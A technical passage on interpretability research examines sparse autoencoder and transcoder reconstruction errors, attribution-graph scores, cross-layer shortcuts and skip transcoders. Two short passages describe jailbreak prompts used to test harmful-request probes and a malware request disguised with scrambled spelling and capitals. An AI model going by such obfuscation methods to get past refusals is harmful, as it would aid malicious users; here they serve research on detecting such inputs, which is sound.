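The AI Safety Camp team tried to find out what the residual-stream errors did. They gave Gemma 2 2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the verb must agree with "girls", not "assistants". The circuit Marks and colleagues had published for this task contained a chain of error nodes at the last token. The chain seemed to lead to a latent for plural subjects at layer 18.

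They first had to correct a problem with faithfulness, the ratio that Arora and colleagues also used. When the model gives the two verbs nearly equal probabilities, the divisor is close to zero and the score can become extremely large. They therefore kept only the prompts on which the model gave the right verb a much higher probability than the wrong one, about 16,400 of 50,500. This lowered the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

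On the remaining prompts, the team set the last token's residual-stream errors to their averages at all but the final two layers, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to their original values while leaving the errors averaged. Restoring the plural-subject latent alone did not fully repair the behaviour, which suggests that the errors did more than help compute that latent. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85.

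Much of the errors' effect on this task therefore seems to pass through latents already in the dictionary. The experiment can't measure how much, because restoring a late latent can also make up for damage along other routes.

The effect was also spread over many layers. Removing the errors from a few neighbouring early or middle layers left faithfulness above 0.7. Among ranges of eight consecutive layers, removing the errors from layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness the most, to about 0.3. Removing latents over equally long ranges reduced it less, even when the latents' total estimated effect was larger. The team didn't consider this strong evidence that errors behave differently from latents, because the measurements were noisy and other parts of a model can compensate when one part is missing.

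### Cross-layer superposition

The team proposed cross-layer superposition as an explanation. This is an idea from Anthropic that several layers may each add part of a feature to the residual stream. An autoencoder might learn a latent only for the finished feature, which would leave the intermediate steps in the error.

Suppose eight layers each add 1 along the direction for a plural subject, and each layer's autoencoder has a latent for this direction that fires only above 4.5. The signal is 1, 2, 3 and 4 after the first four layers respectively, and all of it is in the error. The latent first fires after the fifth layer. If we set the error to zero after the third layer only, the signal loses 3 and ends at 5, so the latent still fires after the eighth layer. If we set the error to zero after every layer, the signal never exceeds 1 and the latent never fires.

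This would explain why removing errors from a few layers has little effect while removing them from many has a large one. It would also mean that errors with tiny variance at each layer could be essential to the result. But ordinary missing features could produce the same pattern if the model used them to compute the latents at layers 18 and 19. The team thought this less likely, because around a dozen autoencoders in a row would all have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. They also considered whether the errors contain older or redundant versions of mechanisms that the latents already represent, but the strong effect of removing the errors counts against this.

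The original hypothesis failed in its narrow form, since restoring one latent wasn't enough. A better test would use crosscoders, dictionaries that assign one latent to a feature across several layers. If cross-layer superposition were the cause, a crosscoder should capture the intermediate steps and reduce the circuit's dependence on errors. The team tried to train crosscoders, but many latents never fired and the reconstructions remained poor, so the cross-layer explanation is still untested.

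### Missing information or an unfamiliar activation?

Removing an error might damage a model even if the error contained no information about the task, because later layers could fail when they receive a vector unlike their normal activations. The commenter who suggested that linear error might contain weak multidimensional signals also raised this objection to the AI Safety Camp results. If the repair came only from the nonlinear part, the error might just keep activations within their normal range.

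The team replied that swapping errors between prompts has its own effect. An error from a prompt with a singular subject makes the model favour the singular verb, even if the rest of the activation comes from a plural prompt. A correction identical for every prompt couldn't do this, because swapping it would change nothing. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, but thought both effects might be present. Nobody in the exchange had tested the linear and nonlinear parts separately.

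The swap shows that the error contains information specific to the prompt, but not that the latents lack this information. Suppose a plural feature has strength 5 and its latent fires at 4, while both are zero for a singular subject. The plural prompt's error contains the missing 1. Replacing that error with the singular prompt's error reduces the feature from 5 to 4, which weakens the model's preference for the plural verb. The error affects the output here, but it contains only a correction to a latent the dictionary has already learned.

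A result from the restoration experiment also complicates the objection. Setting errors to zero should take activations further from normal than setting them to their averages, and without restored latents, zeros did more damage. But once the team had restored latents from the later layers, faithfulness was higher with zeros than with averages, reaching 1.0 with 100 restored latents in layers 16 to 19. The team had no explanation for this reversal, but it suggests that distance from normal activations isn't enough to predict the damage.

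### Probes and steering

Another way to look for useful information is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a vector. In principle, an autoencoder can remove the information a probe needs with little effect on its reconstruction error. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common and their activations differ only along one direction, where the value is 0.1 for harmful requests and −0.1 for harmless ones. This difference accounts for a variance of just 0.01, so omitting it would barely increase the squared error, but a probe on the reconstruction could no longer distinguish the two kinds of request. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that squared error doesn't measure whether a property remains predictable from the reconstruction.

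Smith and colleagues found signs of such a loss at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on prompts from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect even on these prompts, while probes on the reconstruction alone were significantly worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders discard relevant information. The reconstruction might also distort unfamiliar prompts in ways that mislead a probe, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

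When the AI Safety Camp team trained probes with standard logistic regression, probes on the error were no more accurate than probes on the full residual stream. The error probes had seemed more accurate under the team's earlier training method, both for statements about cities and for datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). This was probably because that method's optimiser was sensitive to vector length, and the error vectors were about half as long as the residual-stream vectors. Switching to logistic regression improved accuracy throughout.

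They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's answer. A truth direction learned from the error was less effective than one learned from the residual stream at making the model answer "True". They had trained both with the unreliable optimiser, so this is weak evidence about how much the model uses the error.

### What about MLP errors?

The evidence that MLP errors matter comes mainly from the circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, where removing MLP and attention errors together did some damage. These comparisons didn't separate the two, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the MLP errors. The AI Safety Camp team then focused on residual-stream errors because removing those had a larger effect.

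These errors came from autoencoders on MLP outputs, not from transcoders. A transcoder's error can also include computation it failed to reproduce, so the model might depend on that error more.

Small MLP errors could still matter in combination. In the eight-layer example, each layer contributes 1 to the plural signal. If transcoders missed all eight contributions, the error at each layer would be small, but the entire signal would be lost. Removing one error at a time would not reveal this combined effect.

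A more direct test would be to swap transcoder errors between singular and plural prompts, first at one layer and then at several. If the verb changed only when errors at many layers were swapped together, the model would be relying on small contributions that single-layer swaps miss. Repeating the swap with only the part of each error that existing latents can't account for would show whether the dictionary was missing those contributions.

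## How much of a circuit's attribution passes through error nodes?

In published attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), error nodes typically account for 20% to 40% of the influence on the output. In one graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer, they accounted for 63%. These figures are for dictionaries that replace MLP layers, not for residual-stream autoencoders. They depend heavily on how many steps the graph contains, and a CLT can make the graph shorter by skipping steps that the model actually takes.

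### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with a dictionary often changes the model's output, because each layer's error alters the input to all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on their 18-layer model, using prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When their largest CLT replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of these prompts.

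To account for an output exactly, they build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record each MLP layer's error at every token position, and add these errors back as constants:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

Attention and normalisation are nonlinear too. Ameisen and colleagues hold the normalisation divisors and the attention weights at their recorded values. The attention weights determine how much each head copies from each earlier position. With these values fixed, a head multiplies vectors from earlier positions by a fixed matrix and adds them in fixed proportions.

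The only nonlinearity left is each latent's activation threshold. The value that a latent $t$ compares with its threshold is a sum of direct contributions from tokens, earlier latents and errors:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} c_{t,s}$$

Each term $c_{t,s}$ becomes an edge of the attribution graph. If $s$ is a latent, the term is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight between the two latents. The scores of likely next tokens are sums of the same kind, and they form the graph's output nodes.

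The graph has one error node for each layer and token position, so a 20-token prompt in a 36-layer model gives 720 error nodes. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the local replacement model treats each error as a constant. In the real model, the error depends on the prompt, but the graph can't show how. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the input it was built for, since any other input would produce different errors.

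### Calculating influence

A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues summarise it with two scores. Both start by converting each node's incoming edges to shares that add up to 1:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|c_{t,s}|}{\sum_{s'} |c_{t,s'}|}$$

The influence of one node on another also includes indirect paths. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and the entries of $A^2$ add up the strengths of all two-step paths. Adding paths of every length gives the influence matrix

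$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards through the model.

Every path traced back from the output $o$ ends at a token or an error, so the influences of all tokens and errors on the output add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' part of this total:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{o,s}$$

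The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs instead. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from errors, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v b_v f_v}{\sum_v b_v}$$

where $v$ runs over the latents and the output. The weight $b_v$ is the node's influence on the output, $B_{o,v}$, and the output itself has a weight of 1.

Consider a graph with one token, one latent, one output and two errors. The output takes 0.6 of its input from the latent, 0.3 from an error and 0.1 directly from the token. The latent takes 0.7 from the token and 0.3 from the other error. The influences on the output are:

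| Source | Paths | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Error feeding the latent | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Error feeding the output | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The replacement score is 0.52. In the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.6, and each gets 0.7 of its input from non-error nodes. The completeness score is therefore (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7) / 1.6 = 0.70.

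### How small errors add up

We can relate the two scores by imagining a random walk backwards through the graph. The walk starts at the output and moves to one of its inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. It continues until it reaches a token or an error. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token, and one minus the completeness score is the average probability that a single step lands on an error. If the walk takes $N$ steps on average,

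$$1 - \text{replacement} = N\,(1 - \text{completeness})$$

In the example, the walk always takes one step and takes a second with probability 0.6, so $N$ is 1.6. Multiplying $N$ by 0.30 gives 0.48, the errors' share of the influence.

A graph can therefore have a high completeness score and a much lower replacement score. Suppose a single chain leads from a token to the output, and every node on it gets 10% of its input from an error node. Completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is $0.9^3 = 0.73$ for three steps and $0.9^7 = 0.48$ for seven.

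Path length also explains most of the difference in replacement score between two example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, both for a sentence about patent examiners that ends with "telephone". The CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The graph built with per-layer transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each layer, had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. By the formula, the walk takes about 2.0 steps in the first graph and 2.9 in the second. If it took 2.0 steps in both, the per-layer graph would have a replacement score of about 0.57.

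These four scores describe a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged scores over 260 prompts, and found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved them more than adding latents did. On a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, they report that paths from tokens to the output had an average length, weighted by influence, of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

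CLTs shorten paths mainly where a model strengthens the same signal in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced these with first-layer latents that write to all later layers. Shorter paths also make the graph less fragile, because a single missing latent in a long chain can make it impossible to trace the signal further back.

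### Scores on open models

Zhuo and colleagues give averages over 100 prompts for four CLTs trained on Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLTs had the same number of latents but different rules for choosing which ones are active:

| Rule for choosing active latents | Active per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, ten in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
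| TopK over a batch in training, thresholds in use | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Error nodes account for 38% to 42% of the influence on the output but only about a tenth of the direct input to an average node. The walk takes about four steps in all four cases. With 360 active latents, choosing them across all layers raised the replacement score by 0.04 but lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only about half a percentage point.

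*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for CLTs trained with its open-source software on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with replacement at about 0.8 and completeness at about 0.95. The replacement score was 0.77 in an example graph of GPT-2 completing a sentence about the opposite of "large".

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organisations compared many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters. Within one type of dictionary, replacement scores rose as reconstruction error fell. The researchers also warn that error nodes are too common in many graphs to trace the important circuits.

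Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software, disguised with scrambled spelling and irregular capital letters, and the model refused. In this extreme case, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The graph showed latents related to refusal later in the prompt, but not what had activated them.

The dictionary had probably seen little text like this in training, so it may have lacked the right latents or activated the wrong ones. The failure is therefore not good evidence that the model spread its computation over many small contributions. But it matters for anyone using these graphs to study unusual or adversarial inputs, because an average over ordinary text is a poor guide to such inputs.

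### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

The CLT for the patent sentence and the best CLT for Qwen have almost the same replacement score, 0.61 and 0.62, but their completeness scores are 0.80 and 0.90. If both groups calculated completeness the same way, errors provide twice as much of the average node's input in the first case, but the paths traced back from the output are only half as long. The models have 18 and 36 layers, and their CLTs average 88 and 360 active latents per token. We can't tell from the replacement score alone which dictionary captures its model better.

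The choice of prompts also affects the replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below about 82%, and if that token was rare and hadn't already appeared in the prompt. These filters exclude many cases where the model could copy a word. Copying may allow strong direct edges from a token to the output, which raise the replacement score without involving any latents.

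The same dictionary can score differently depending on prompt length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on graphs built from autoencoders, using 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both rose as conversations grew longer. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread computation over more latents, but it does not establish the cause.

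Researchers also calculate the scores in different ways:

- Ameisen and colleagues average over several possible output tokens, weighted by probability, while Zhuo and colleagues use only the most likely one.
- Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token at the start of each GPT-2 prompt and exclude it from attribution, because GPT-2's first token has unusually large activations.
- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions used on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, that give credit only to latents that someone has placed in a group.

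Pruning also greatly increases the share of attribution counted as error. Full graphs are too big to read, so researchers remove nodes with little influence and count their contributions as error. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, where the model completes an acronym, a light setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70, and a stricter one kept 27 and gave 0.58. If one graph is pruned and another is not, the difference in their scores may reflect the pruning rather than a worse dictionary.

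### Absolute values and many small contributions

The formula for $A$ uses the absolute values of contributions, so contributions that cancel each other still count in full. Suppose a latent receives +1 from an earlier latent, +10 from one error and −9 from another. The errors contribute 1 in total, the same as the earlier latent, but their share of the influence under the formula is 95%. If the +10 and −9 came from latents and the +1 from an error, the error's share would be 5%.

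Absolute values are a practical compromise, because signed contributions can nearly cancel and make the shares very large. Contributions of +10 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, so dividing by their sum gives shares of 100 and −99. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses signed contributions but never lets the divisor fall below 80% of the sum of absolute values. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) found that, in graphs linking the sentences of a model's written reasoning, signed values without normalisation flipped back and forth and grew out of control.

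They also give more weight to latents than to errors. The formula counts each latent separately, but an error node is a single vector, so contributions inside it cancel before the formula takes an absolute value. For example, a hundred contributions of size 1 with random signs typically add up to a size of roughly 10. They would count as about 10 units in one error node, but as 100 units if the dictionary had an active latent for each.

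The errors' share can therefore understate computation that is spread over many small contributions, and a dictionary with more active latents can get a higher replacement score without a better reconstruction. The JumpReLU dictionary for Qwen had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from MLP neurons instead of latents. A graph that includes every neuron leaves no error, so its replacement score is 1.0 and is no longer informative.

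Researchers can get a smaller graph by training sparser dictionaries or by pruning the graph more heavily. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches and estimate that, for a graph of a given size, it is best to train with about five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should contain, then prune the rest.

### Influence isn't the same as effect on predictions

A dictionary can preserve a model's predictions better even as errors account for more of its attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions when all of them replaced MLP layers at once. This lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 and barely changed the average FVU (0.226 to 0.23). The replacement score, which is lower when errors account for more of the graph, fell from 0.723 to 0.705, although they had expected errors to matter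 less.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch when they compared neurons with transcoders. With 10 to 100 active units per token, public Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the strongest neurons, but neurons with a learned correction preserved predictions better. The TopK transcoders they tested did not score higher than the neurons.

Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score but found the results unstable and noisy, so they continued to train on reconstruction error.

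Influence seems to be a reasonable guide to the effects of individual latents. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. They didn't test error nodes this way, and we can't infer from the correlation for latents whether an error node with 10% of the influence matters as much as a group of latents with 10%.

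### What a graph without errors would still omit

Even a graph with no error nodes would leave out what determines where the model attends. For instance, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", attention heads in a language model can find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the name that followed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for such a text, edges run directly from "Sally" to the output and to latents that promote this name. These edges raise the replacement score, but they don't explain why the model copied "Sally" rather than another word in the text.

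Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that knowledge affected the output through the attention weights, which are fixed in the graph.

The graphs also include only active latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that make it decline to answer, and recognising a familiar person or fact suppresses them. This suppression can be the main reason the model gives an answer, but the suppressed latents don't appear in the graph. Neither score counts the omission as an error.

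### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

A CLT can also raise its replacement score by computing a result differently from the original model. Its latents can write to any later layer, so a latent in the first layer may directly produce a result that the original model computes in several steps.

Take a small model with three inputs, $p$, $q$ and $r$, each either 0 or 1. Its first MLP layer detects whether $p$ and $q$ are both on, and its second combines the result with $r$:

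$$u = \text{ReLU}(p + q - 1), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(u + r - 1)$$

A faithful dictionary would have one latent for $u$ in the first layer and another for $v$ in the second. But a CLT could use two latents in the first layer instead:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(p + q + r - 2), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(p + q - r - 1)$$

The latent $z_1$ fires only when all three inputs are on, and writes both $u$ and $v$. The latent $z_2$ fires when $p$ and $q$ are on but $r$ is off, and writes only $u$. Together they reproduce both layers exactly for all eight combinations of inputs.

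Both dictionaries have zero error and a replacement score of 1. But $u$ causes $v$ in the model, and the second CLT's graph omits this step. If we removed $u$ between the two layers, the model would no longer produce $v$, while the CLT would predict no change.

Sparsity favours the shortcut because it needs only one active latent when all three inputs are on, while the faithful dictionary needs two. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on a latent's activation and on the combined length of its decoder vectors. If $z_1$ writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for two separate latents. The penalty also levels off for large values, which further favours one latent that writes more over two separate ones.

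When dictionaries are imperfect, the shortcut can also improve the replacement score. If every node took 10% of its input from errors, a three-step path would have a strength of 0.73 and a two-step path 0.81, so leaving out a step would make the graph seem more complete.

It is harder to tell whether this happens in real language models, because nobody knows the true circuit. Ameisen and colleagues point to a possible case in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen activate a latent for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also occurs in the model, the CLT misrepresents the computation.

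The distribution of active latents in Qwen's CLT also fits the idea that the CLT skips steps. Layer 3 has 13.8 active latents on average, even though its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer has only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain that early latents can help reconstruct all later layers with little added penalty. But the pattern doesn't prove that the CLT skips steps, because the features may really persist through the model.

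Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at latents in public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled its closest neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. They regard this as preliminary evidence that connections across layers don't match the model's own computation. But a feature that several layers build together might also resemble no single neuron, and a CLT would be right to represent it with one latent.

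Interventions can test for shortcuts more directly than either score. Ameisen and colleagues changed an early latent in both the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how the change spread. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Some divergence is inevitable because the local replacement model holds its errors constant, while in the original model they would change with the activations.

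Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so they aren't a reliable standard for judging CLTs. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones, despite higher replacement and completeness scores.

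## Can a linear path or a narrower domain recover what is missing?

A linear path and a narrower domain each recover part of what is missing. Adding a linear path to a transcoder lowers its error without making its latents harder to interpret, and residual-stream autoencoders trained only on medical text explain 15% to 20% more variance than general ones. But neither result shows clearly what was missing, because a linear path can carry sparse signals as well as dense ones, and narrower text may be easier to reconstruct.

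### Skip transcoders

Paulo and colleagues proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the MLP layer's input to the usual sum of latents:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The latents $z$ are sparse as before. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ acts on every token and doesn't count towards $L_0$. Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders and were equally interpretable.

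The linear path is meant to ease the limit on rank described earlier, since $W_{\text{skip}}$ can respond to input changes along every direction. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same on every token, so with 32 active latents per token, a skip transcoder's responses on two tokens still differ by a matrix of rank at most 64. The path can match the MLP layer's average response to small input changes, but not all the ways that response varies with the text.

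The gain from a skip path also limits how much of an ordinary transcoder's error can be linear. Suppose we freeze a trained transcoder and fit a linear map from its input to its error. Adding this map to the output gives a skip transcoder with the same latents. Training everything together could only do better, so at the optimum

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{skip}} \;\le\; \text{FVU} \times \big(1 - R^2_{\text{error}}\big)$$

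where $R^2_{\text{error}}$ is the share of the error's variance that the map predicts. If a skip path lowered the FVU from 0.20 to 0.16, for example, a linear map could predict at most a fifth of the ordinary transcoder's error. Comparing the two kinds of transcoder at the same width and $L_0$ therefore gives an upper limit for the regression that seems to be missing from the literature.

Extra parameters alone would explain only a small gain. For a model with $d$ dimensions, the matrix has $d^2$ weights, the same number as $d/2$ latents. In Gemma 2 2B that is 1,152 latents, or 7% of a 16k-latent dictionary. If error fell with width as it did in the cross-layer transcoders of Zhuo and colleagues, 7% more latents would reduce it by only about 1%.

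### Is the linear part always on?

A skip path can improve a transcoder even if no part of the MLP layer's output is both linear and present on every token, because a matrix applied to every token can still output zero on most of them. Suppose an MLP layer reads a rare feature along direction $v$ and writes it at the same strength along direction $v'$. If no other feature overlaps with $v$, the matrix $v'v^\top$ reproduces this exactly and outputs zero whenever the feature is off. If the ordinary transcoder had no latent for this feature, the skip path has recovered a rare feature that the transcoder missed, not a dense component.

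The path can also approximate nonlinear computation that the latents miss. Take the earlier example of a layer that detects when two independent features, each on for 10% of tokens, occur together:

| Input features that are on | True output | Best linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.01 |
| One | 0 | 0.09 |
| Both | 1 | 0.19 |

If no latent detects the combination, adding the linear approximation lowers the average squared error. But the approximation also writes a little of the output feature on the 18% of tokens where only one input is on, although the MLP layer writes nothing on those tokens.

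Signals that are always on would also contribute to the gain. A skip path can carry a signal that would otherwise need a pair of opposite latents, which leaves more of the sparsity budget for other features. Researchers could separate these cases by measuring whether the path's output along each direction comes from a few tokens or from nearly all of them.

### Skip paths in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 transcoders and cross-layer transcoders with and without skip paths. In a cross-layer transcoder, each skip path runs from a layer's MLP input to that layer's MLP output, even though the latents also write to later layers. Skip paths lowered the FVU at a given $L_0$ for both kinds of dictionary.

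They also compared attribution graphs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on a prompt that ends partway through an acronym. With skip paths, both kinds of dictionary needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output. They used only one prompt and counted latents, without testing whether the graphs with skip paths were more faithful to the model.

McDougall and colleagues give cross-layer superposition as one reason for the design. If a feature is spread over several layers, an MLP layer may partly rotate or pass on what earlier layers wrote. A linear path can handle this, so the latents need to represent only what is new or nonlinear.

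### Does a better encoder help?

A dictionary might have the right directions while its encoder picks the wrong latents or strengths. The encoder computes each latent's input separately, so it can't lower one latent when another already accounts for the same part of the activation. Suppose two decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4), which is five times the second direction. If the encoder uses the same directions with thresholds of 2, the latents fire at 3 and 5, and the reconstruction is (6, 4). Using only the second latent, at strength 5, would reconstruct the activation exactly.

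We can avoid such mistakes by solving for the code directly on each token. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) notes that methods of this kind have a long history outside autoencoders. One of them, gradient pursuit, starts with no active latents and repeats two steps:

1. It finds the latent whose decoder direction best matches the remaining error and adds it to the active set.
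2. It adjusts the strengths of all active latents to reduce the error further.

Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to the frozen decoders of Gemma Scope autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They used the same number of active latents on each token as the original encoder had. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

If poor encoding were the main source of nonlinear error, a stronger encoder should have reduced it more. Gradient pursuit isn't guaranteed to find the best code, so some encoding mistakes may remain. But nonlinear error might persist even with perfect encoding.

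Suppose part of the activation is Gaussian noise spread evenly over a hundred of the dictionary's own perpendicular directions. A code with a limited number of active latents reproduces some of these components exactly and drops the rest, and the choice varies from token to token. If the code captures a share $p$ of the noise's variance, the best linear prediction of each reconstructed component is $p$ times the true component. The error then divides into

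$$\underbrace{1 - p}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{linear}} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

With ten active latents, the best possible code captures about 44% of the variance. If the original encoder captured only 40%, switching to the best code would reduce total error from 0.60 to 0.56 but slightly raise the nonlinear part, from 0.240 to 0.246. A dense component can produce the pattern that Engels and colleagues observed, so nonlinear error doesn't necessarily come from a fault in the dictionary's directions or encoder. The example doesn't show that real activations contain such noise.

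Another remedy is to keep the dictionary and adapt the model to it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) fine-tunes the model with small low-rank updates while a fixed autoencoder's reconstructions replace the original activations. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in prediction loss caused by the substitution. Fine-tuning can therefore repair some of the damage from reconstruction error without recovering the error itself, perhaps because later layers learn to correct for the dictionary's distortions. However, the autoencoder then describes a slightly different model from the original.

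### Can earlier layers predict the error?

The residual stream at a layer is the sum of the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Each of these parts has its own Gemma Scope autoencoder, whose latents might contain information that the next residual-stream autoencoder misses. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with 16k latents and an $L_0$ of about 60. They fitted a separate linear regression from each part's reconstruction to the error of the layer-20 residual-stream autoencoder.

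The earlier reconstructions predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. We can't add the percentages for different parts, because their reconstructions may contain the same information.

Predicting errors from earlier latents could be useful for attribution graphs, where error nodes have no incoming edges. If earlier latents predict a tenth of an error, a researcher could trace that tenth further back in the graph. The rest would still be unexplained, and a regression can't show whether the earlier latents cause the error or merely occur on the same kinds of text.

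The layer-20 autoencoder's own reconstruction did much better, predicting 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead, because nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. As derived earlier, nonlinear error equals the best linear prediction of the reconstruction, $Cx + c'$, minus the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ itself. A regression on both $x$ and $\hat{x}$ would therefore predict nonlinear error perfectly, however good or bad the dictionary. A regression on $\hat{x}$ alone predicts less than 100% only because $\hat{x}$ doesn't determine $Cx$ exactly.

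In the one-dimensional example above, where a latent's threshold is too high, the reconstruction predicts 12% of the nonlinear error even though the dictionary isn't missing any features. The figures for earlier components are more informative, because their reconstructions don't appear in the formula for the layer-20 error.

### Training on medical text

A dictionary trained on a narrow domain doesn't need latents for concepts outside that domain. A feature for infectious mononucleosis might be active on one token in a million in general text but one in ten thousand in medical text. A medical dictionary could therefore learn this feature when a general dictionary with the same number of latents would not.

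O'Neill and colleagues collected about 195,000 medical examples, 183,000 of them from a single dataset of entrance-exam questions. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with widths from 16k to 1 million latents for the larger model. At every sparsity level, the medical autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope autoencoders. Inserting their reconstructions into the model also degraded its predictions less.

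Linear regressions predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error, as described earlier. These dictionaries' latents were also more specific, with some for taste sensations, hair cells in the ear and an enzyme test that distinguishes bacteria. By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues' examples of Gemma Scope latents include ones for the word "often", forms of the verb "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

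This pattern favours the explanation that the general dictionary lacked latents for some features. The language model and layer were the same and the dictionaries had comparable widths and sparsity, so the main difference was which features were common enough in the training text to get a latent. If the general dictionary's error had mostly been a dense component common to all text, training on medical text should have helped much less.

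But medical text may also have a simpler dense component. O'Neill and colleagues gave all their examples the same format so that the dictionary would need fewer latents for layout. This format alone might make many tokens easier to reconstruct, especially when most of the data consists of multiple-choice questions. It would help to test whether the activations need fewer principal components to explain, say, 90% of their variance in medical text than in general text.

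The widest dictionaries also had little training data for their size. Training used 49 million tokens, about 3,000 per latent for the narrowest dictionary but only 47 for the widest. If the test activations came from the same examples, part of the widest dictionary's advantage could come from memorising the text. Memorisation is less of a concern for the narrow dictionaries, which had a similar advantage.

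A stronger test would measure how much of the general dictionary's error on unseen medical text lies along medical latents that have no close match in the general dictionary. If these latents accounted for most of the improvement and fired on few tokens, missing features would be the likely explanation.

### Models with separate sparse and dense parts

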